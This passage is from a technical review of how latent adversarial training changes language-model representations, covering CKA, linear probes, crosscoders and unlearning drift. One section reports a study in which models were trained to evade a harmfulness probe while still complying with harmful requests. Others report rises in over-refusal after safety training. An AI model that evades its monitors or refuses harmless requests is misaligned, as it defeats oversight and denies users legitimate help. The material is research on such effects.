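Yi and colleagues plotted Llama-3-8B's activations before and after LATPC training, and the change fits this behaviour. Before training, the harmful-looking prompts mostly lay among the plainly harmless ones. Afterwards, they lay between the harmless and harmful groups. The training therefore also changed how the model represents prompts that resemble the ones it targets.

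In Mistral-7B, over-refusal rose from 22.5% to 83.1% after training and fell to 45.0% with the correction. In Gemma-7B, it rose from 13.1% to 48.5% and fell to 33.1%. The correction, a shift along a single direction at each layer, therefore undid much of the increase. The models probably still represented what these prompts asked for, and refused because the activations had moved towards the harmful side. However, Yi and colleagues counted refusals and didn't check whether the restored answers were as good as the original model's.

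Leaving the correction out at any one layer made little difference to over-refusal. In this case, the change was spread across layers, though it was confined to roughly one direction in each.

### What two-dimensional plots can show

Both papers also plotted harmful and harmless prompts along two principal components of the activations, and their results seem to conflict. Yi and colleagues found that LATPC training preserved the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and moved jailbreak prompts further from the harmless ones. Abbas and colleagues found that LAT reduced the separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

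The two papers may disagree partly because they plotted different layers. Yi and colleagues plotted layer 28, at or near the end of both networks, while Abbas and colleagues plotted layers 1, 2, 8 and 20. In the LAT version of Llama-2, the two groups did separate, but much later in the network than in the other two versions.

The two studies also trained different weights. Yi and colleagues updated adapters only at layers 8, 16 and 24, plus layer 30 in Mistral-7B. Everything before layer 8 stayed frozen, so activations there were identical to the original model's on any text. Their method couldn't have produced the changes that Abbas and colleagues saw in early layers.

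Principal components show where activations vary most, which need not be where the groups differ, so even plots of the same layer in the same model couldn't establish how well the groups separate. Suppose activations for harmful and harmless prompts average +2 and −2 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, giving a total variance of 5 along that direction. If the next two directions have variances of 4 and 3, a plot of the first two components will show two clear groups. If training then raises those variances to 8 and 6, the groups will overlap in the plot, because the direction that separates them now ranks third. But a linear classifier that uses this direction would be 97.7% accurate both before and after training.

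Something like this may have happened in the LAT version of Llama-2, where the second component of the activation differences grew from about 5% to 20% of the total. Training a classifier on all 4,096 dimensions and testing it on new prompts would be a much better test than the plots.

Such a classifier would only show whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Two models could make this distinction equally well but represent arithmetic quite differently.

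### Fine-tuning on noisy data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports layer-by-layer similarity scores between models fine-tuned on corrupted data and a control fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. The LAT comparisons lack such scores. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B to classify sentiment, answer questions and translate English into French. They corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples with wrong labels, typing errors or grammatical mistakes, then compared the models on the same clean test set.

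Comparing clean models trained with different random seeds showed how much CKA scores vary by chance. The lowest score was 0.890, while the noisy models measured against this baseline scored 0.11 to 0.42. Wrong labels caused the largest changes. Except in Qwen2 on translation, the early layers generally stayed similar and the differences grew in later layers, where the models represent more of what the task requires.

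The representations also changed on test examples where the model's prediction stayed the same. For Qwen2 on sentiment, with 40% of the labels wrong, the final-layer CKA was 0.612 on examples with unchanged predictions and 0.260 on the others. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence of an unchanged representation, and this should also hold for LAT. However, a low CKA may come mainly from one dominant direction, which in a sentiment classifier could well be the one that separates positive reviews from negative ones.

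The size of the change probably doesn't carry over to LAT, because wrong labels teach a model to give wrong answers, while LAT keeps the desired answer and disturbs the activations that lead to it. Typing errors are closer to LAT, since they disturb the input but leave the answer correct. With typing errors in 40% of the examples, Llama-2's sentiment accuracy was 94.1%, the same as with clean data. The concentration of change in later layers may not carry over either, because a KL penalty constrains those layers. All the test inputs also came from the task the models had trained on, so they correspond to target inputs, not far ones.

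The result of a single training run can depend heavily on its random seed. Three Llama-2 models trained with 40% of the labels wrong, differing only in their seeds, scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% on sentiment. LAT is probably more stable, since its labels are correct, but a result from one LAT model could still be partly due to chance.

### Drift on retained data after unlearning

Unlearning studies address collateral change more directly, because researchers can measure how far the representations of material they meant to keep have shifted. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, mainly with Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model. They tried to make it forget either a single set of scientific abstracts and computer code or a long series of such sets.

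After a single unlearning request using plain gradient ascent, which has no retention term, the model's CKA with the original stayed close to 1 at every layer, and the main direction of variation barely changed. Both were measured on the material to be forgotten. Yet plain gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the retained data from 65.5% to between 49.5% and 54.0%, depending on the learning rate. CKA can therefore stay close to 1 despite a capability loss several times larger than those reported for LAT. Xu, Yue and colleagues explain that a small change near the output can alter many answers while the deeper representations stay much the same.

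They also measured drift over long series of requests. At each layer, they computed how far the average activation had moved in the plane of the original model's first two principal components, then averaged the distances over all layers. The table gives the results for gradient ascent after 100 requests, and again after the researchers briefly retrained the model on the forgotten data. The distances are averages over four runs.

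| Learning rate | Stage | Accuracy on retained data | Drift on forgotten data | Drift on retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Unlearned | 14.4% | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| | Retrained | 65.2% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Unlearned | 6.2% | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| | Retrained | 65.0% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Unlearned | 0.0% | 133 | 121 |
| | Retrained | 1.8% | 105 | 95 |

Without a retention term, the retained data moved 71% to 91% as far as the forgotten data, so most of the movement was not specific to the target. Xu, Yue and colleagues report a consistent pattern on unrelated text as well. The individual distances are uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the 6.9 is 0.3 to 13.4), but the retained data drifted less at all three learning rates.

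At the two lower learning rates, accuracy on the retained data fell almost to zero, but retraining on the forgotten data alone restored it. The forgotten data could hardly have taught the model everything it seemed to have lost, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights. At the highest learning rate, the drift was more than ten times larger and retraining restored almost nothing. The size of the drift before retraining therefore helped predict whether the model would recover, while accuracy alone did not.

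Another version of the training included a retention term and changed only the weights that mattered most for forgetting. In two experiments with 50 requests each, the forgotten data moved by 11.8 and 26.0, while the retained data moved by 6.3 and 8.4, or 53% and 32% as far. The retention term and the restriction on the weights may both have contributed to this result, but the learning rates and numbers of requests also differed from those in the table.

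LAT resembles this last version more than plain gradient ascent, because it nearly always has a retention term and often trains only adapters. The distances don't carry over to other models, since they depend on the scale of each model's activations, but the ratio is easy to measure in any model.

Latent adversarial training should likewise change the representations of inputs far from the targeted behaviour, though less than those of target inputs, and the retention term should determine much of the difference.

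### Adversarially trained image classifiers

Researchers have compared robust and ordinary networks for longest in image classification. Adversarial training there works like LAT, except that it usually perturbs the image itself.

In 2022, researchers used CKA to compare an adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their representations differed substantially across the layers, even for clean images, though early layers generally differed less than later ones. Accuracy on clean images was 94.9% for the ordinary network and 86.4% for the adversarially trained one. Networks trained to withstand common corruptions, such as changes in weather or lighting, differed less from ordinary networks than adversarially trained ones did. This suggests that searching for damaging perturbations contributes to the difference,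 although the corruptions may also have been milder.

*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that the layers of adversarially trained networks resemble one another more, as measured by CKA, than those of ordinary networks, whether or not the training used labels. The adversarially trained networks also represented clean and perturbed images similarly, which is the aim of the training. Comparing a LAT model's layers with one another on unrelated text would take little compute and could show whether LAT has the same effect.

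Klabunde and colleagues re-examined a related claim from 2022, that robust networks converge on nearly the same representations. They compared robust networks with each other, so their results don't show how far a robust network's representations are from an ordinary network's. On ImageNet, the more robust networks had more similar representations but agreed less often in their predictions. By three of the four similarity measures, two networks' representations were slightly more similar for images on which their predictions differed than for images on which they agreed.

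The networks' predictions differed mainly because of their final layers. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced each network's final layer with a newly trained linear classifier, the predictions agreed more often. A LAT model could likewise lose a few points on a benchmark because of a change near its output, while its earlier representations stayed nearly intact.

The large differences between robust and ordinary image classifiers are a poor guide to how much LAT changes a language model's representations. The robust classifiers learned their representations during adversarial training, whereas LAT only briefly fine-tunes a model that is already trained, with a retention term to limit how much it changes. A smaller change of the same kind is plausible. But the clean images in these experiments came from the same collections as the classifiers' training data, so the results can't show whether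 such a change would affect how a LAT model represents text unlike anything in its LAT training data.

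## Whether unrelated concepts can still be read from the activations

Linear classifiers, called probes, can also test for concepts unrelated to refusal, such as whether a sentence is in French or has a plural subject. Probes complement CKA, which can stay near 1 even when a layer has lost a concept that accounts for little of the variance in its activations.

### How a probe works

To build a probe for sentiment, a researcher collects several hundred positive and negative reviews, runs them through the model, and records each review's activation x at one layer and token position. Logistic regression then finds weights w and an offset b that make the score

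```
w · x + b
```

positive for as many positive reviews as possible and negative for as many negative ones. The model itself doesn't change. The researcher then scores new reviews that played no part in the fitting.

Accuracy is the share of new reviews that fall on the correct side of zero. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive review scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, not on where the boundary lies.

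A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. According to *AdaptiveK* (2025), earlier work did this for sentiment and found that changes along a single direction control whether a model's output is positive or negative.

### Three controls

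A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and training the probe to predict it. Their linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real ones and 92.8% on the random ones. Its accuracy on the real parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about the language model, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

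The random-label score also depends on the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this score dropped substantially when the probes read from a model with random weights. If LAT made individual words harder to identify from the activations, the random-label score would fall, and the gap between real and random labels could widen even if the concept were no easier to read. A comparison should therefore report both scores for each model.

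Random labels work best as a control when they preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, because a probe could have done well just by inferring the position. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC. For film reviews, one could similarly shuffle labels among reviews of the same film.

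The next control is a classifier whose only input is the text, for example as word counts. If it performs as well as the probe, the probe's success may show only that the activations still encode the words. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used even simpler baselines, including one based only on prompt length.

The test data should include examples from another source, because a probe can learn quirks of one dataset. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes for harmfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 90% accurate on the usual test data but only 65% accurate on data of a different kind.

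### Transferred and refitted probes

There are two ways to use a probe to compare a LAT model with its original. A transferred probe is one trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the LAT model. A refitted probe is trained afresh on the LAT model's activations for the same texts. Comparing their scores with the first probe's score on the original model gives four possible results:

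| Transferred probe | Refitted probe | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Little has changed that matters for reading the concept |
| Fails | Works | The concept has moved but is still there |
| Fails | Fails | The concept is no longer linearly readable at this layer |
| Works | Fails | The refitting went wrong, perhaps for lack of examples |

If both probes fail, the model might still encode the concept nonlinearly or at another layer. Researchers should run the same tests on a matched control.

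The examples need to be chosen so that the words alone don't give the answer away:

| Concept | Examples | Shortcut to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive and negative film reviews | Words like "excellent"; include phrases like "far from excellent" |
| Grammatical number | "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", read at the last word | The number of the nearest noun |
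| Factual truth | Paris and Tokyo, each paired with France and with Japan | Particular names; here each occurs equally often in true and false statements |
| Language identity | The same passages in English and French | The words themselves; read the activations at numbers and names that both versions share |

If only the refitted probe worked for factual truth, the LAT model would still separate true statements from false ones. It might also answer factual questions as well as before, provided its later layers had adjusted. If neither probe worked at any layer, the model would probably answer more of those questions wrongly.

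A change in how sentiment is represented would be weaker evidence of far-reaching effects than an equal change for grammatical number. Harmful requests often contain unpleasant words, so refusal training could easily affect sentiment, while grammatical number has no obvious connection with refusal.

### How much rotation a probe can survive

A transferred probe can keep working even if the concept's direction has rotated considerably. Suppose the probe's scores for each of two classes follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The separation d′ is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. If we draw one score from each class, their difference has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

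```
AUC = Φ( d′ / √2 )
```

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For d′ = 3, the AUC is 0.983.

Now suppose that training rotates the direction between the class means by an angle θ, and that the activations within each class vary equally in every direction (isotropic Gaussian noise). The old probe measures only the part of the separation that lies along its own weights, which is d′ cos θ. A rotation of 30 degrees reduces 3 to 2.60:

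| Rotation | Separation seen by the transferred probe | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.967 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 |

Rotating the concept's direction by 30 degrees lowers a transferred probe's AUC by only 0.016, so a high AUC doesn't show that the direction has stayed the same. A refitted probe would score 0.983 at every angle.

A constant shift, by contrast, can lower a probe's accuracy without changing its AUC. If every activation moved by 1.5 standard deviations along the probe's weights, the ranking of the texts, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same. But the mean of one class would lie on the boundary, and accuracy would fall from 93% to 75%. Adjusting the offset b would restore the accuracy. Reporting both measures therefore helps distinguish a shift from a rotation.

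### Grammar after adversarial fine-tuning

The closest evidence on unrelated concepts comes from BERT. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, fine-tuned it on four text classification tasks, both normally and with adversarial perturbations of the embeddings. The normally fine-tuned models serve as matched controls. The researchers then fitted new linear probes for grammar to the last layer. The largest differences followed training on film reviews:

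| Refitted probe | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 94.7% | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| Types of grammatical relation | 92.1% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Sentence structure | 79.3% | 66.6% | 74.2% |

On all four tasks, all three probes did best on the original model, second best on the adversarially trained one, and worst on the one given ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made grammar harder to read from the activations, but the adversary reduced this effect.

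Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested subject–verb agreement, which depends on grammatical number. They hid the verb and checked whether BERT scored its correct form higher than the incorrect one. Because this tests the model's own predictions, it shows both whether the information is present and whether BERT uses it. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 78.2% after ordinary training on film reviews, but only to 88.3% after adversarial training. When the models were trained to detect subjective sentences instead, the ordinary model did slightly better than the adversarial one.

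These results count against the expectation that an adversary always spreads change to more representations. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that ordinary fine-tuning lets a few words dominate the representation of a sentence, and that adversarial training reduces this effect. They also found that adversarial training made the models' representations harder to compress into a few directions. In LAT, by contrast, Abbas and colleagues found that the differences between harmful and harmless requests became more concentrated.

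The BERT experiments somewhat favoured fine-tuning with the adversary, because the researchers used a grammar test to choose the perturbation size. They also ran each kind of fine-tuning only once per task. The fine-tuning had no retention term to protect BERT's grammar, so the adversary had more damage to prevent than it would have in LAT.

### Probes moved to distilled and chat models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared transferred and refitted probes in language models. He trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger reasoning model, R1.

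The training set, XSTest, contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process and about killing a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt missing from its training data. The table gives the AUCs, with the angle between the two models' safety directions (the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones):

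| Base model | Base | Distilled: transferred, refitted | Rotation | Chat: transferred, refitted | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875, 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872, 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897, 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925, 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903, 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926, 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942, 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938, 0.948 | 17.1° |

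The transferred probes' AUCs changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change. In all eight successors, the refitted probe's AUC was 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred probe's. So the concept had moved a little, but the transferred probe could still read most of it.

In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the refitted probes' separation, more than the 82% to 86% the cosine rule predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes, but he treats this as exploratory because it is based on only four models.

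The probes' advantage over text-only classifiers was less consistent. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, well below all the probes. On 1,974 prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, it scored 0.640, while the base models' probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. These probes also classed 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts as unsafe. The transferred probes still worked on OR-Bench, where their AUCs changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

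The result most relevant to collateral change comes from Tsatsos, who compared the safety direction with 38 unrelated directions built from the same prompts, using labels such as whether a prompt began with "How" or was longer than the median. Distillation rotated the unrelated directions about as much as it rotated the safety direction, and it rotated the length direction even more. The same comparison would be easy to run on a LAT model. If LAT rotated the harmfulness direction much more than the unrelated ones, the change would appear to be fairly specific. The test should also include text with no connection to safety, since even Tsatsos's unrelated labels describe safety prompts.

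None of this training was adversarial, and the only concept he probed was harmfulness, which is the target of refusal training. The rotation would probably differ in size under LAT, because a few hundred steps of LAT is much less training than 800,000 long examples. In his preliminary run, models trained by reinforcement learning alone barely changed, with average cosines of at least 0.9998 between their activations and the base model's.

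### Training a model against a probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows much clearer cases of a concept moving. The researchers trained two models to stop a probe from detecting harmfulness in the models' replies. The models were Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. They fine-tuned each with low-rank adapters for 50 steps, using a KL penalty on harmless conversations as the retention term.

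Three kinds of probe were compared. A frozen probe was trained on the original model and then left unchanged, an updated probe was trained further after every change to the model, and a retrained probe was trained from scratch each time.

The models quickly evaded the frozen probe. The probe loss fell to zero during training, but the models continued to comply with harmful requests. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had shifted together across the probe's fixed boundary but remained separable. This is the constant shift described above, which accuracy would detect more readily than AUC. Some of the movement in harmless replies came directly from the training, which applied the probe loss to them too.

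Updated and retrained probes reduced harmful compliance, and their weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. The harmfulness direction itself may have rotated less because, as Tsatsos points out, two regularised probes can have different weights even when the underlying directions match.

Newly fitted linear probes could still detect harmfulness after all three kinds of training. When the training had used a single linear probe, the new probes' AUC was 0.87 or 0.88 in Mistral, compared with 0.88 originally, and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.89 originally. When it had used a group of 16 nonlinear probes, the new probes' AUCs were 0.84 to 0.87.

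When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a dessert recipe, but a new probe gave its highest harmfulness scores to the word "bomb". The model may have retained the harmful meaning without using it in its reply, or the probe may have been responding only to the word itself.

These experiments show that a KL penalty on harmless conversations doesn't prevent large changes in hidden activations. The chosen Llama checkpoints scored between 0.60 and 0.62 on MMLU, compared with 0.61 before training, so the changes had little effect on this benchmark. But the training in these experiments was designed to act on the concept that the probe measured. LAT doesn't target sentiment or grammatical number, so any change in how the model represents them would probably be much smaller.

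### Looking for changes without choosing the concepts first

Probes can test only for concepts that someone thought to label. A crosscoder instead learns a dictionary of features from the activations of two models, and can therefore reveal unexpected changes. For each text x, it computes a strength f_j(x) for every feature j and reconstructs both models' activations from the same strengths:

```
h_original(x)  ≈  Σ_j  f_j(x) · d_j(original)  +  b(original)
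h_trained(x)   ≈  Σ_j  f_j(x) · d_j(trained)   +  b(trained)
```

Each feature has one direction d_j in each model, and only a small fraction of features are active at a time. If d_j is long in the trained model and close to zero in the original, the feature appears to be new. Researchers then read the texts that activate it most strongly to work out what it represents.

But many apparently new features are artefacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced them to the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. In the standard version, an active feature costs

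```
λ · f_j(x) · ( ‖d_j(original)‖ + ‖d_j(trained)‖ )
```

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

One artefact, complete shrinkage, occurs when the crosscoder drops a feature from its reconstruction of the model in which that feature is weak. Suppose that f_j = 1, λ = 0.2, and a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the trained model's activations and 0.1 to the original's. Leaving the concept out of the original's reconstruction adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error, while including it in full adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the sparsity penalty. The crosscoder therefore sets the original's direction to zero, so a concept that training only strengthened appears to be new.

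In the other artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses separate features for each model to represent a concept that both models share. A shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models adds λ · f_j · (1 + 1) to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add λ · f_j · (1 + 0) plus λ · f_j · (0 + 1), which is the same amount, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature.

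To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues rescale each supposedly new feature to fit the original model's activations as closely as possible, then measure how well it explains them. They also check whether the feature's contribution appears in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, which indicates shrinkage, or in its reconstruction, which indicates decoupling. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed these checks.

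A method called BatchTopK largely avoided the problem. It drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, so representing one concept twice uses two of the available places. The chat-only features it found included ones that responded to false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, and several reasons to refuse.

A crosscoder used to compare a LAT model with its original can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts. It also misses part of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the activations that Gemma's crosscoders failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about chat behaviour as the part they captured. Finding no new features would therefore not prove that nothing had changed.

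### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

The change from LAT may also be small, which makes it hard to find. An ordinary crosscoder reduces its loss most by reconstructing common features that both models share, so it can miss a slight change that appears in only a few texts. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. Only features outside the group reserved for shared ones can contribute to this reconstruction, so the shared features can't represent the change.

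They tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including some that had learned false facts and some that had learned to hide a secret word. In all ten, it found at least one feature that influenced the trained behaviour when they added it to the activations or subtracted it from them. The best of the older crosscoders did so in six. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every non-shared feature had nearly equal lengths in both, so the method didn't produce a false difference.

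It also found a change outside the subject of the training. In models trained on bad financial, medical or sporting advice, one of the two main features controlled refusal. Strengthening it made the models refuse even harmless questions, and weakening it made them answer harmful ones. Strengthening the same feature also caused refusals in the original models, so fine-tuning had probably altered an existing mechanism. Someone testing only for financial or medical knowledge would have missed this change.

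None of the ten models had been through LAT. No published study appears to have compared a LAT model with its original using a crosscoder, or using transferred and refitted probes for unrelated concepts. A first attempt could train one crosscoder on the original and the LAT model and another on the original and a matched control, using the same general text for both. Features that changed only in the LAT comparison might be due to the adversary, and new probes could test whether the concepts those features represent had moved or become unreadable.

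## Whether localized change explains the small capability losses

Without direct measurements of a LAT model's representations of unrelated text, it is tempting to infer them from benchmark scores. The argument has two premises:

1. LAT lowers benchmark scores only a little.
2. A large change to unrelated representations would lower them a lot.

If both are true, LAT can't have changed unrelated representations much. People usually go on to explain the small losses by saying that the change is localized, meaning confined to whatever the model uses for refusal or hazardous knowledge.

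The first premise mostly holds, and it is much stronger than the second. The losses attributed to the latent adversary are usually under three percentage points. But this evidence covers only the abilities researchers have tested, and an average score can stay about the same when some answers improve and others get worse.

### Large internal change without any loss

In a two-layer linear network y = VWx, doubling W and halving V leaves every output unchanged. The same holds if any invertible matrix M multiplies W, as long as its inverse M⁻¹ multiplies V:

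```
V M⁻¹ · M W x = V W x
```

The hidden activation, however, changes from Wx to MWx. For example, let W be the identity, V = (1, 1) and x = (3, 1). The hidden activation is (3, 1) and the output is 4. Let M rotate the activations by 90 degrees and make them ten times longer. The hidden activation becomes (−10, 30), which is perpendicular to the old one, and VM⁻¹ becomes (−0.1, 0.1). The output is 1 + 3, which is still 4.

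So the second premise isn't true in general. There is some evidence that training can produce such a change. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, studied a network of this kind that learned to reproduce its input, one random example at a time. After the network had learned the task, the randomness of the examples kept shifting its weights slightly. Training corrected the shifts that raised the loss, but the others accumulated, and the hidden activations slowly rotated while performance stayed stable. Activations for inputs that appeared more often rotated more slowly.

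This drift is a random walk, and nothing in the loss pushes the network along it. A few hundred updates of LAT might therefore not take a model far. But the latent adversary can push the network towards longer activations, because a perturbation of fixed size has less effect on them. In the example, a perturbation of length ε could shift the original network's output by up to 1.41ε but the altered network's by at most 0.141ε, so LAT would favour the altered network.

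Even the last hidden layer can be dissimilar in two models whose outputs nearly match. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for a class of models that includes next-token predictors. These models score each possible output by the dot product of a final activation with a vector for that output. If two of them give exactly the same probabilities, then under a mild condition their final activations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. A small KL divergence does not guarantee this. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose divergence shrinks towards zero while their final activations stay fixed, with no linear transformation relating them. They did this by lengthening the output vectors until both models give almost all the probability to the same output. The models' probabilities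 for the other outputs still differ, but these are so small that the difference adds little to the divergence.

The construction also reassigns the output vectors. LAT with adapters on the attention and MLP parts doesn't change those vectors, so it couldn't reproduce the construction exactly. The weakness that the construction exploits is still relevant, because a chat model often assigns nearly all the probability to one next token.

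### How much a real transformer could compensate

Defenders of the second premise can reply that a transformer has much less freedom than this toy network. Its residual stream carries information past every layer, and LAT often trains only low-rank adapters. Adding residual connections to the toy network shows how much these two facts restrict it. The stream after the first layer is now (I + W)x, and the output is (I + V)(I + W)x. To multiply the stream by M and have the second layer undo this exactly, training has to change the weights by

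```
ΔW = (M − I)(I + W)
ΔV = (I + V)(M⁻¹ − I)
```

The residual connections allow this, but the rank of M − I, which is the number of independent directions that M changes, limits the ranks of both updates. A general rotation of 4,096 dimensions would need full-rank updates. With one rank-64 adapter on each layer, M can change at most 64 directions.

That rules out a wholesale change of coordinates in one step, but it does not limit the size of the change along those 64 directions. In some models, one or two directions account for most of the variance in the middle layers, and an M − I of rank one is enough to double the activations along one direction. The number of directions that can change also adds up over layers. Assogba and colleagues put rank-64 adapters on both of the matrices through which a layer writes to the residual stream, so each layer's adapters can directly alter what it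 writes along up to 128 directions. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, that adds up to as many as 4,096 directions over 32 layers, the full width of the stream.

Real layers are also nonlinear, which makes exact compensation harder, but compensation only has to be approximate, and only on the texts sampled during training. Mistral and Llama models trained with low-rank adapters and a KL penalty could still evade a probe while their MMLU scores barely changed.

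The second premise is more defensible if it is limited to random changes. Altering a model's activations at random would probably lower its scores, because random changes rarely cancel out. But a retention term penalizes changes that affect the output on its sample texts, so the changes that remain after training are disproportionately ones that don't affect that output. Good benchmark scores are therefore least informative for abilities that resemble the retention data. They are more informative for abilities that the retention data don't cover, which researchers have tested much less.

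### Small internal change with a large loss

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by comparing two output scores. The "yes" score minus the "no" score averages +1 when the correct answer is yes and −1 when it is no, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the model is right 84% of the time. Suppose also that the final activations have a length of about 100, and that moving them one unit along a certain direction raises the difference between the scores by 1.

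If training moves every activation one unit along that direction, accuracy rises to 98% on the yes questions but falls to 50% on the no questions, so the average is 74%. The cosine similarity between each activation and its original is still about 0.99995, and CKA is exactly 1 because the shift is constant. This ten-point loss is far larger than the losses LAT usually causes.

In unlearning, plain gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's performance on retained data by more than ten points while CKA stayed close to 1. So the size of a capability loss doesn't show how extensive the change in representations was.

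### Four kinds of localization

Even if the change were localized, it would matter in what respect. People use the word for at least four different things:

| Localized by | What it means | Example | What may still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Training alters only a few layers | RMU trains the weights of three layers | Activations in every later layer |
| Direction | Activations at a layer move along only a few directions | The correction to LATPC, which uses one direction per layer | Activations for any input |
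| Weights | Training alters few weights, or alters them by a low-rank matrix | Rank-64 adapters | Activations for any input, at any layer |
| Input | Activations change for only some texts | The aim of RMU with its retention term | Any layer or direction, for those texts |

A change that is localized in the weights can still affect most inputs. A gradient step on one example changes a linear layer's weights by a matrix of rank one, the lowest rank a change can have, but it shifts the layer's output for every input whose activation isn't perpendicular to the example's. If the example's activation is close to the average activation, which nearly all texts share to some extent, the update shifts the representation of nearly every text. At this layer the change is localized by direction, since all the shifts lie along the same one, but the next layers are nonlinear and can turn this common shift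 into different movements for different texts.

LAT set-ups often train only a small number of weights without localizing the change in any other obvious way. Duddu and He trained rank-64 adapters equivalent to about 2.1% of the model's parameters, but placed them on every attention and MLP matrix.

Only localization by input would directly explain the small losses. If the activations for a history question are the same as before at every layer, the answer must be the same. The other three kinds of localization may make damage to unrelated abilities less likely, but they don't prevent it.

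### Size of change and importance for the output

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared how much parts of a model change during ordinary fine-tuning with how much those parts matter, in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They trained all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, with two datasets for each task.

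To find the parts that matter for a task, they treated the model as a graph in which each connection carries the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, to the input of a later one. They then removed the decisive information from the text, for example by masking the word "tedious" in a film review. They used the gradient to estimate how much the correct answer's lead would fall if a single connection carried the signal from the masked text instead of the original. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and checked them by actually making the replacement. Performance dropped by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections.

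The important connections were concentrated in certain layers, generally not those where attention patterns had changed most. CKA between each model and its original fell most in roughly the last tenth of the network. Li, Sen and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is "only weakly correlated" with its causal relevance. They base this on comparing layer-by-layer plots and give no coefficient, so it is unclear how weak the correlation is. After LAT, then, the layer with the lowest CKA is not necessarily the one responsible for a lost answer.

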